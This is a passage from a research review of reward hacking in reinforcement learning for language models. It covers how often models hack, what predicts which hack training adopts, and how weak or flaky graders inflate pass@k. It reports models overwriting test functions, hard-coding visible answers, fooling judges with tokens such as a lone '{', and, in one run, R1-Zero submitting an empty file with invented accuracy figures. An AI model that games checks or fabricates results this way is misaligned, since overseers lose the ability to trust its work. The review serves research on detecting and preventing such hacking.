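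After this fine-tuning, models hacked in almost none of their answers, yet several learned to do so within 100 steps of RL. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, hacked in 85% of its answers under ordinary sampling and 96% when it always chose the most probable token. When the experimenters repeated the procedure without the cheating examples, hacking stayed near zero throughout RL, and the true reward rose to about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried with this model. A starting hack rate too low to notice in a casual test therefore determined whether the model learned to do the task or to cheat.

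The share of cheating examples also mattered. In another experiment, with three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Hacking began latest with 5%. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked in about 80% of its answers at all three levels, whereas Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set and at roughly half with the other two. The share of hacks seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B's hack rate stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on 15,599 examples, even though they included nearly twice as many hacks as the 100 in the 5% set.

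Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether hacking carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests did so by copying values from them or returning a constant. The hack rate is the share of these passing solutions that it judged to be hacks.

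Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's hacking rate rose from 0.04 before fine-tuning to 0.41 after RL, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rose from 0.03 to 0.38. Fine-tuning caused part of each increase, and RL caused the rest. Qwen3-8B's rate was still only 0.03 after fine-tuning and reached 0.17 after RL. The RL did not use any HumanEval problems. The hacks also changed, from rewriting the puzzle's checking function to hard-coding visible answers in HumanEval.

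These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.09% from LeetCode, which counts attempts among all responses. The HumanEval figures are shares of accepted answers, an estimate of h/(c + h). If a model passes the visible tests half the time, a rate of 0.04 corresponds to h = 0.02, and 256 samples would include a hack more than 99% of the time. The starting figures are also small enough for errors by the judge, GPT-5-nano, to matter. Human annotators agreed with it on 75% of the checked HumanEval answers from the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on 80% of those from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The rise to about 0.4 is therefore much better supported than the exact starting rates of 0.03 and 0.04.

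### Models that did not adopt the hack

Khalifa and colleagues also ran RL on eight models without the extra fine-tuning. Six got better at the puzzle without learning to hack, but Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did learn to hack. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended with a hack rate of about 60%, and its hacks always changed the target. In one example, it could not reach 57, so it set the target to 175, a number it had already produced. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been fine-tuned on o4-mini's hacks, almost always hacked by rewriting the checking function. A model can therefore acquire a hack with or without fine-tuning on bad examples.

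Most of the eight models were tuned. Khalifa and colleagues describe all eight as instruction-tuned, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B are the names of releases that had received only pretraining. If the names are accurate, these two runs provide a little evidence about base models, and it is mixed, because the 7B model learned to hack and the 3B model did not.

A hack rate that stays near zero could mean that the model never sampled the hack, or that it did and training failed to amplify it. Each run generated more than 100,000 answers, so a steady rate of 0.09% would have produced about a hundred hacks or more. The six models must have hacked less often than that, or produced hacks that training did not make common. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is more informative because it was fine-tuned on each cheating example five times, which should have given hacks at least some probability, but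 its hack rate stayed near zero throughout RL.

The six models included Qwen3-4B, whose hacking rate rose from 0.09% to about 79% on LeetCode. On Countdown-Code, it did not learn to hack without the cheating examples, and even with them its rate stayed below 20%. Besides having a different loophole, the LeetCode runs sampled twice as many answers per problem and trained a small set of added parameters at a learning rate more than 20 times higher. Even so, the same starting model can adopt one available hack almost completely and largely ignore another, so a developer cannot assume that RL will amplify every rare hack.

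The availability of honest solutions may explain part of the difference. If a model often solves the puzzle, its correct answers compete with the hack for reinforcement, but on harder tasks the hack may have no competition. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained four models on 1,461 difficult programming-contest problems with a test program that the models could defeat in three known ways, such as ending the program with a success signal before any test could fail. A stricter test program, used only for measurement, blocked all three.

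When the prompt described the three exploits, the share of answers that passed the weak test program rose in all four models, while the share that passed the strict one stayed near zero. A prompt that forbade hacking delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. In a second set of runs, the models had instead been trained on synthetic documents describing the exploits, and the RL prompt did not mention hacking. All four again learned to hack, but they favoured different exploits, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B hacked later and less often than the others. Every run started from an instruction-tuned model, and the experimenters supplied knowledge of the exploits, so the results show what RL can do with a known exploit on hard problems, but not how often a model would produce one unaided.

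### Two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining

The experiments above measure a model before and after a known RL run, but outsiders can usually compare only finished versions of large commercial models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 received mainly fine-tuning on worked examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went directly to RL. V3 exploited the benchmark's tasks in 0.6% of evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero did so in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

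In the benchmark, a model uses a command line, Python and files to complete tasks such as training a small classifier, finding the cause of a fault in service logs or making a program faster. A grader outside the model's workspace recomputes the results. A separate set of fixed rules searches the record of commands and file accesses for exploits, such as reading the grader's private data, editing a checking program or fabricating an intermediate file. In one run, R1-Zero read the program that would check its submission, found that the program never loaded the trained classifier, then submitted an empty file and invented plausible accuracy figures. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false positives and no missed exploits.

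The exploit rate is not quite the same as the hack rate h, because the rules flag an exploit even if the final result is correct, much as the LeetCode labels record an attempt alongside a correct solution. Neither model received a reward for these tasks during the evaluation, so the comparison also measures only behaviour that each model acquired in its earlier training.

Each model attempted 40 tasks of six separately scored steps, plus 35 longer chains of tasks, for 275 evaluations in total. V3's rate corresponds to about two exploits and R1-Zero's to about 38. The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although steps within a task are not fully independent. Thaman also reports a large gap in each of the four task families, with V3 between 0.4% and 0.8% and R1-Zero between 12.1% and 15.8%. The family rates deserve less weight because each family has only 60 separately scored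 steps. A single flagged step would be 1.7%, more than double V3's highest reported rate.

Harder versions of the tasks, with the same opportunities to cheat, also raised V3's rate from 0.6% to 3.9% and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. A rate measured on easy tasks before training can therefore be several times too low for the harder tasks a developer plans to train on.

Thaman describes the DeepSeek comparison as observational and treats it as evidence about whole training pipelines, not about RL alone. Models from other companies show a similar pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o exploited 0.9% of evaluations, while its reasoning model o3, which had much more RL, exploited 11.8%. But GPT-4o and o3 also differ in many other ways. Extensive RL may make exploits more likely without making them inevitable, since two Claude models trained partly with RL had no recorded exploits on the standard tasks.

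The comparison also lacks the exploit rate that the ceiling check needs, which is that of the pretrained-only model from which both V3 and R1-Zero were trained. Thaman did not include that model among the 13 tested, and it might not follow instructions or use tools well enough for a fair comparison. If it exploits 0.6% of the tasks, RL multiplied the rate by 23 in producing R1-Zero. If it already exploits 14%, RL barely changed the rate, and the fine-tuning that produced V3 removed nearly all of the exploits.

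## Does the starting rate of a hack predict whether and when training adopts it?

Qwen3-4B adopted the LeetCode loophole almost completely but mostly did not adopt those in Countdown-Code. If developers could predict such differences from the starting model's samples, they would know which loopholes to close before training.

Research from 2026 seems to disagree about whether a hack's starting rate predicts if and when training adopts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, by Lyu, Zhao and Qin, uses starting rates to predict which hack a model will adopt first. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report from Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted RL training, claims that no hack is too rare for training to amplify. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 RL runs on coding problems and found that the starting rate does not determine when hacking takes over.

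Comparing the starting rates of several hacks helps predict which one a model adopts first. Whether it adopts any of them before training ends depends on both their starting rates and how many answers the run samples. The step at which most answers become hacks depends heavily on the training settings.

### Which hack a model adopts first

Lyu and colleagues studied judges, which are language models that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Some judges accept a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Such a pattern earns a reward only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it, so the experimenters defined

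exposure = answers per training step × rate at which the model produces the pattern × rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it.

Exposure is the number of rewards a pattern is expected to earn per step at the start of training. It equals the number of answers per step times the pattern's contribution to the hack rate h, which is the rate at which the pattern appears times the rate at which it fools the judge when it appears. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge half the time has an exposure of 2.56.

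To measure the judges' errors, Lyu and colleagues chose 14 types of pattern and submitted an example of each as the answer to 471 problems. The seven judges differed greatly. xVerify, a small model, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, while the much larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% and almost nothing else. R1-Distill-Verifier, which was fine-tuned from a small DeepSeek model, accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. Yet it graded ordinary answers more accurately than the original (97.9% against 93.3%). A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how easily a model can exploit it.

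Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model the experimenters planned to train, produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers, or about one in 9,200. Even if a judge had accepted every one, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03. So the experimenters planted the patterns through fine-tuning. They took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers and replaced about a quarter of them with the patterns, so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They prepared three starting models and rotated the percentages among the patterns, so that every pattern appeared once at each percentage. Because the judges stayed the same, the experimenters could separate the effect of the model producing a pattern more often from the effect of the judge accepting it more often.

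The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps each. Four judges each graded six runs, three on hard problems and three on easy ones. Three other judges each graded three runs on hard problems, and the remaining three runs were controls that used a model without planted patterns. The experimenters counted a pattern as exploited when the share of all answers that were wrong in that way but accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

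The model exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the rate at which the model produced a pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of the 12 runs and the highest production rate in only 2. In 5 runs, it had neither.

The judge's error rate alone predicts whether a pattern takes off at all nearly as well as exposure does. Across the 24 runs with the first four judges, an exploited pattern had higher exposure than an unexploited one in 97.4% of comparisons, and a higher judge error rate in 93.7%. The 12 successes are also not fully independent, because those runs began from only three starting models.

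Six later runs provide a cleaner test, with only two planted patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In one run, the model claimed to have used an "advanced algorithm" in 2.1% of answers, and the judge accepted this claim 61% of the time. The model cited unnamed theorems as proof in only 0.6% of answers, but the judge accepted that claim 90% of the time. The algorithm claim had the higher exposure, 3.33 compared with 1.35, and the model exploited it first. The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs, as the experimenters had predicted before training.

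Exposure at the start predicts only which hack training adopts first. In four two-pattern runs, the judge accepted the first hack less often than the other pattern. In three of those runs, the other pattern followed 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. Once the first hack fills most of a GRPO group, the group's average reward approaches that hack's acceptance rate, so a pattern that the judge accepts more often becomes more common if the model still samples it. Idealised reweighting would have kept the rarer pattern rarer on every prompt where the judge accepted both.

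Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a fixed rule blocking one pattern, and the model exploited an unblocked pattern in all four. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern the model had originally exploited, which delayed the first exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps. Exposure predicted which unblocked pattern the model exploited in three of the four runs, while the judge's error rate alone predicted it in none.

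### Why hard prompts favour hacks

All 12 runs that led to exploitation used hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight tries. The model had solved the easy problems five to seven times in eight, and no run on them led to exploitation, even though some patterns in those runs had exposures as high as 9.4. The exploited patterns had exposures as low as 1.92.

GRPO's scoring explains much of this difference. Suppose that the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group. An accepted answer's reward is 1 − q above the group's mean, and the standard deviation of the rewards is √(8q(1 − q)/7). Dividing the first by the second gives the answer's score, or advantage:

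√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

This version uses the sample standard deviation, so a single accepted answer in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.47 instead of the 2.65 given earlier. During the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. The advantages are 1.7 to 2.0 for hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 for easy ones, so each accepted hack was reinforced about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems. In versions of GRPO that do not divide by the standard deviation, an accepted hack would still have about twice the advantage on hard problems.

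Rejected attempts also affect adoption, because training reinforces a pattern on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's other answers. R1-Distill-Verifier's 63% acceptance rate for "{" is far above the average on hard problems but close to it on easy ones, where the model gains almost nothing by switching to "{". When Lyu and colleagues replaced exposure with a score that included this comparison, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 97.4% to 99.3%, mainly because the score ranked patterns on easy problems lower.

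The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole result. But other experiments had similar results. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares training sets of equal size in which the starting model solved 20% or 49% of problems. Without a monitor to catch hacks, every run on the harder set learned to hack. On the easier set, 60% of runs did, and hacking began later. *Kevin* (2025) trains models to write fast programs for graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model in that project often copied the reference program it was meant to improve. Its developers offer the same explanation, that hacks were probably the only answers with a positive reward. They switched to a more capable model, which still found some hacks.

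Very easy tasks can also encourage hacking if the grader rewards the hack in addition to the task. Prime Intellect trained a model to write short texts under rules about sentence length, vocabulary and punctuation. The reward combined a score for following the rules with a secret bonus for using the word "silver". When the model had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never managed, half the texts contained the word after 38 steps. When the score was the average over seven rules and could improve gradually, this took 77 steps. With only the easiest rule, the model had a perfect task score from the start, and the word reached half the texts after 47 steps.

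A difference in reward explains the apparent conflict between the last result and the finding that easy problems prevented exploitation. With an accept-or-reject grader, a model that already answers correctly cannot earn more by hacking. In the keyword experiment, a text that followed the rule perfectly still earned more if it contained "silver". Once every text followed the rule, including the word was the only way left to score above the group's average.

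An attempt to make the hack incompatible with the task also backfired. Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", which appears in "silver". Many ordinary words also contain the letter, so the rule limited how well the model could do on the task, and the hack spread further.

### How rare can a hack be?

Prime Intellect's claim about rare hacks comes from a simpler version of this experiment. Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a secret reward for using one particular word. The prompt had no other requirements. Each word had its own run of 100 steps, with 128 stories per step.

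| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Words that were more common initially spread sooner, but even "Tuesday", which initially appeared in about one story in 640, appeared in nearly half of the stories by the end. Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe and that rare hacks only take longer to spread.

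The experiment shows only that a word with a starting rate of 0.16% can spread within about 100 steps when training rewards it every time. It did not test anything rarer. The word took no skill to write, worked in every story, and had no correct answer to compete with. A hack in a coding task may need several correct steps, work on only some problems, and compete with honest solutions.

The starting rates are also imprecise. The three lowest match one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories (five batches of 128). If Prime Intellect measured them that way, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.004% to 0.87% for "Tuesday" and from about 0.1% to 1.4% for "Ocean". Chance could partly explain the order of the rare words and the apparent gap of more than 55 steps between "Tuesday" and "Copper".

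In the experiments with judges, rarity mattered within the available training time. None of the three control runs without planted patterns led to exploitation in 300 steps. In a separate run, the original model was trained against R1-Distill-Verifier, one of the most easily fooled judges, and produced the patterns only five times in 76,800 answers. About eight would be expected at the natural rate of one in 9,200, so training had not made them more common.

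But the patterns may still be common enough for other runs to find. In the longer run from *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a different model trained against the same judge began to produce single symbols and meaningless text without any planting. Evidently, a hack that does not appear in 300 steps can appear with a longer run, another starting model or different settings.

For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote about 750 coding problems with graders open to 26 kinds of exploit, and included hints in the problem descriptions. It then trained Qwen 3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters under many RL settings. Unless the prompt asked the models to look for exploits, they learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In one run, the gap between the rewards from the weak and secure graders grew only a fifth as fast as the reward itself, and part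 of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the weak grader missed.

The starting model may explain some of the difference. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When not asked to hack, gpt-oss-20b exploited about 25% of the new cases, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%. RL has less to amplify in a model that learns each exploit separately than in one that learns a general habit of looking for exploits. A low starting rate alone does not distinguish these two kinds of model.

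Training can also fail to adopt a hack because the hack rarely accompanies good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) gave a judge artificial biases, such as a preference for self-praise or for particular words. They trained Qwen3-4B against each bias separately in two subject areas. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight settings and did not appear in the other two.

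For each of the six cases, Wang and colleagues compared how often the favoured feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before hacking began. On instruction-following tasks, the odds of a favoured word appearing were 1.09 times as high in good answers as in poor ones, and hacking began at step 116. For self-praise, the odds ratio was 0.53, and hacking began at step 478. They suggest that training on good answers also reinforces whatever features those answers contain, so a feature more common in poor answers takes longer to spread. The relationship is tentative because it rests on only six cases, but it depends on how a feature is split between good and poor answers, which the overall starting rate does not show.

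*Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyses theoretically when hacks become a larger share of accepted answers, assuming very small updates in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Whether the share grows depends on the sum of a bias term and a leakage term. The bias term is proportional to the current share of hacks and is never negative. The leakage term can be negative, but it is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. When hacks are rare, the bias term tends to be small, so their share may rise or fall depending on the leakage term. Measuring the starting hack rate gives no information about the sign of the leakage term.

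### When most answers become hacks

Deng and colleagues studied timing on a much larger scale. Their 325 training runs on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B produced more than 19.3 million answers and covered 33 combinations of model, loophole and training settings, which they call recipes. Most runs used the LeetCode environment in which the model can overwrite the test function. In the others, the prompt showed a few example tests and asked for the shortest code that would pass them, and a program that passed only those tests earned the full reward.

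Before training, they sampled 1,024 answers per prompt for the overwriting loophole and 256 for the visible tests, and labelled each answer as correct, a hack or neither. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the answers were hacks. Some models with a higher starting hack rate reached onset later than models with a lower one. The same starting model could also reach onset at very different steps under different training recipes.

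Chance also had a large effect on when hacks came to dominate a run. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times, then repeatedly split the runs into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to predict that of the other. The average error was 23.5%. Even after five runs with the same model, data and settings, a developer could not predict precisely when hacks would dominate the next ones.

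SimHack is a simulator built to predict the onset of a hack without running the full recipe. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, with initial values taken from samples drawn before training. At each simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities, scores them much as GRPO would, and updates the probabilities on every prompt. The sizes of these updates come from real reference runs, so the simulator includes the spread of a hack from one prompt to another.

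The simulator, fitted to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted the median onset for eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%. This is less than half the error from using five real runs. The 11.3% is slightly too favorable because it includes a recipe for which both methods had zero error. That recipe's learning rate was less than half the usual value. Both errors would be zero if no run reached the 50% threshold, because such runs count as reaching it at the final step. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

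The order of the problems strongly affected when hacking began. Starting with the easiest problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because it leaves the hard problems together at the end, where few correct answers compete with hacks. They used the simulator to choose four orders that should delay hacking, then tested them in real runs. On average, the onset came 96.6% later than with four standard orders, and accuracy before the onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The problems and the starting model were the same throughout, so the starting hack rates could not have predicted this difference.

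Sampling more answers per prompt also made hacking dominant in fewer steps. With 64 answers instead of 16, a group is more likely to contain a rare hack, which training can then reinforce. But each step produces four times as many answers, so the model may not have needed fewer answers in total to learn the hack.

In the runs with visible tests, it matters which accepted wrong answers a developer counts. Before training, most programs that passed only the visible examples were ordinary wrong attempts. Programs that clearly hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer but eventually dominated, probably because hard-coding works on many problems. To find where such hacks start, Deng and colleagues used the simulator to rank prompts by how much rewarding a hack on one prompt raises the hack rate on others. Sample answers from the three top-ranked prompts were all shortcuts, including one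 that returned fixed outputs for a few inputs and 0 for everything else.

### Consequences for the ceiling check

The hacks that training is most likely to adopt first also inflate a ceiling measured with the training grader the most. In the main experiment by Lyu and colleagues, every exploited pattern had a starting exposure of at least 1.92 rewards per 256 answers, a hack rate of at least 0.75%. If that rate were the same on every prompt, the training grader's ceiling at k = 256 would be at least 0.85, even on prompts the model could not solve.

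A perfect reference grader would not have helped the check in these runs, because the original model had solved every "hard" problem at least once in eight tries. Even if some of those successes were lucky and the true rate was only 2%, the true ceiling at k = 256 would be 0.994. A problem can therefore be hard enough to give hacks a large advantage in GRPO but far too easy for the ceiling to reveal them.

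A developer can use the starting model's samples to decide which loopholes to close first, provided something other than the training grader identifies the hacks. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 answers from each starting model for each set of problems and used fixed rules to recognise the 14 patterns. This took about 5% as many answers as one training run. But the rules cannot recognise a hack that nobody has thought of, and after the developer closes one loophole, the next most exposed may take its place.

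Predicting when training will adopt a hack is much harder. In the experiments with judges, doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to the first exploitation. The fitted formula gives about 138 steps for an exposure of 2 and 68 steps for an exposure of 4. On LeetCode, a starting hack rate of 0.09% with 256 answers per step is an exposure of 0.23. The formula gives about 1,300 steps for that exposure, but hacks outnumbered correct answers after roughly 80 to 100. The two studies measured onset differently, but that cannot explain the gap, because the five-percentage-point rise used in the judge experiments should come before hacks form a majority. The formula was fitted to one model and one set of training settings.

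The keyword runs suggest another relationship. Prime Intellect found that, above a starting rate of about 1%, doubling the rate saved only three to five steps. This is expected if the word's frequency grew exponentially, because each doubling of the starting rate would then save a fixed number of steps. If the model instead had to collect a roughly fixed number of rewards before the hack took off, doubling the rate would halve the time. Lyu and colleagues also tried a formula based on exponential growth. It matched their onset times somewhat less well than exposure did, but 14 cases are too few to rule it out.

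A hack absent from 4,000 sampled answers probably has a rate below 0.075%, but it could still appear in a long training run, which may sample hundreds of thousands of answers. EleutherAI has considered comparing a hack's estimated rate with the total number of answers in a run, so that a developer could dismiss hacks too rare to appear. Such low rates are hard to measure. In experiments with gpt-oss-20b, EleutherAI gave the model the opening words of reasoning that might lead to an exploit, then corrected the estimate for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. Early in training, the estimates were about 350 to 100,000 times too low, because most of the first exploits followed ordinary reasoning that never mentioned cheating.

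Four types of exploit in that experiment did not appear at all in the first three rounds of sampling, each with nearly 4,000 attempts. By the last round, the model used them in 44% of attempts. The model was fine-tuned on examples of other exploits, which pushes it towards hacking more directly than RL does, so the rise may not be as fast under RL. But a list of hacks compiled from the early samples would have missed all four.

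## How far does a base model's pass@k fall when a stricter grader marks the same answers?

Pass@k counts whatever the grader accepts, so a stricter grader can lower it without any change in the model. How far it falls depends on k. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly in 13% of tries, and in another 22% writes a wrong answer that a lenient grader accepts. Replacing that grader with a perfect one cuts pass@1 from 0.35 to 0.13 and pass@10 from 0.99 to 0.75. At k = 50, pass@k is above 0.99 with either grader, because the model almost certainly produces at least one correct answer in 50 tries.

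Estimating a model's ceiling requires a large k, and at large k a stricter grader substantially lowers pass@k only on prompts where correct answers are very rare or absent. A grader that accepts many wrong answers can therefore still give roughly the right ceiling.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

A serious attempt at a program can be wrong and still pass every unit test if its bug appears only on inputs the tests never try. Yue and colleagues trusted unit tests for code because passing them all is "nearly impossible to achieve by guesswork", which is reasonable for random guesses but doesn't address this kind of error.

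Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made an early systematic study of such programs. They used HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short Python problems, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many hidden tests to the same problems. They had 200 answers to each HumanEval problem for most models, and at least 50 to each MBPP problem for every model. They ran the original tests first, then the extended tests on the programs that had passed. A program that passed both counted as correct, so the true error rate would be higher if the extended tests also missed bugs.

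On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, more than 10% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those that passed, and this share fell close to linearly as single-try accuracy rose, across several model families. Stroebl and colleagues did not test whether the same trend holds within a single RL run. If it does, weak tests inflate the starting model's score more than the trained model's.

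More sampling doesn't remove these errors. If a developer samples programs until one passes the original tests, the chance that this program is correct on a given problem is c/(c + h), where h now covers every wrong answer that the tests accept. Extra tries make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't change this ratio. For some of the weaker models, the average of this ratio over all problems was below GPT-4o's accuracy in a single try, so they could not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling.

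Across a whole problem set, a program that passes only after several tries is more likely to be wrong, because the model solves the easy problems first. Stroebl and colleagues model Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval as answering correctly 87% of the time on the easier 58% of problems and 13% of the time on the rest, with the original tests accepting a quarter of its wrong programs. With these numbers, a program that passes on the first try is wrong 16% of the time. This rises to 42% when the first pass comes on the second try and 58% when it comes on the third, and levels off at 63%. In the actual samples, the rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradual for the Code Llama models.

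How far the ceiling falls is a different question. In this simple model, the hard problems have c = 0.13 and h of about 0.22, as in the example at the start, so their pass@256 is close to 1 under either set of tests. The ceiling would fall on problems where the 13% average does not apply and the only programs that pass are wrong. A developer can find those problems only by running a second set of tests. Stroebl and colleagues note that the errors they found "would have been invisible" if the original tests had served as both filter and benchmark. The ceiling check misses the same kind of error if the developer also uses the training grader to measure the ceiling.

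These results weaken the general argument that unit tests make pass@k reliable, because the grader used in training may be no more thorough than HumanEval's original tests. They do not overturn the coding curves of Yue and colleagues, who used HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench (a set of recent contest problems). In 2026, RL researchers including Deng and colleagues regraded the starting model's samples before training.

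### When the stricter tests are wrong

Most of the wrong programs that Stroebl and colleagues show are ordinary mistakes. One is supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounds them down to whole numbers. The original tests miss this error because they use only whole numbers. Another program sorts number words such as "three" and "one" but drops duplicates.

Other examples are more debatable. One program builds a correct string but takes too long on large inputs. Another is meant to find all words of at least four characters and splits the text at spaces. It fails an extended test because it leaves the full stop attached to a sentence's last word, though the task does not seem to have mentioned punctuation. A stricter grader may therefore enforce one reading of an ambiguous task, and part of the fall in pass@k reflects that choice.

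The extended tests also had bugs. MBPP+ had 378 problems left after its developers withdrew 21 broken ones. Stroebl and colleagues found 28 more on which the extended tests rejected every program that had passed the original tests, whichever model wrote it, mainly because a comparison function raised errors on very large numbers. If they had kept these problems, the stricter pass@k would have been zero on 7% of MBPP+ regardless of the model's ability. Using such an underestimate as a ceiling can make honest training look like hacking.

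*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a study of how many problems models solve in up to 10,000 tries, also reports errors in both directions. On SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 real issues from software projects on GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% in one try and 56% in 250. But 34 of the problems had flaky tests, which could pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. For 30 of these, even the official solution sometimes failed. In two cases, the task involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, and some of the model's programs passed only when their unsorted output happened to be in the right order.

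Flaky tests become more of a problem as k grows. If each of 250 wrong programs has a 5% chance of passing, at least one will almost certainly pass. Brown and colleagues ran the flaky tests 11 times on each program and took the majority result. In this example, that would reduce the chance of any wrong program passing to about one in 700, though it would not help against a wrong program that passes more than half the time. When they removed all 34 problems with flaky tests, the score still rose with k much as before, so flaky tests do not explain the main result.

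The tests in CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, have the opposite fault of rejecting correct programs. Of 122 problems with known correct Python solutions, 35 had at least one such solution that failed the tests. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive number. A program created many of these faulty tests by altering existing ones. Adding tests this way can catch more wrong programs but also reject more correct ones.

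If the tests accept only one in five of a model's correct programs, the model needs about five times as many tries to reach the same pass@k. The pass@k ceiling is then too low at moderate k but recovers as k grows, unless the tests reject every correct program the model can write. RL can also teach the model which valid outputs the tests accept, so the reward may rise above a ceiling measured with too few samples, even though every accepted program is correct.

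### Right answers with wrong reasoning

The usual grader for math problems checks only the final answer. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniformly random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and 1,024 such guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. A language model's guesses are not uniform, and a model that takes a plausible shortcut may reach the right number much more often.

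Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with an accuracy below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model had solved 25 such problems and used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of them. The RL-trained model did so on 23 of 25. In visual mathematics, the starting model and the RL-trained model each did so on seven of eight problems.

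For AIME 2024, the researchers first removed problems that looked easy to guess. They asked the base model for answers without reasoning and dropped problems it got right sometimes but less than 5% of the time, which left 18 of the 30. The base model had solved seven of the hardest problems. The researchers set one aside because its solution was ambiguous and had missing steps, and five of the other six had at least one valid solution. For the RL-trained model, four of six did. Requiring valid reasoning would therefore lower the base model's score on the 18 problems by one problem, or 5.6 percentage points, and by two if the ambiguous solution also failed.

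The check supports the claim that the base model can solve many hard problems properly, but it leaves out the problems whose answers are easiest to guess. In a separate comparison, the same 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. At least five of those 23 must be among the 12 that the filter removed, so the reading did not cover them.

Readers can also disagree about which solutions are valid. Yue and colleagues print one AIME solution as an example of correct reasoning. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all of four items. The model sets up the right equation but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Both sums are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other, and it reaches the correct answer of 73. A reader interested in the method might accept this solution,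 but one who requires every step to be true would reject it.

Brown and colleagues got similar results when they read 105 GSM8K solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all with answers that matched the answer key. They judged 96 valid and six invalid. On problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 solutions were valid and one was not.

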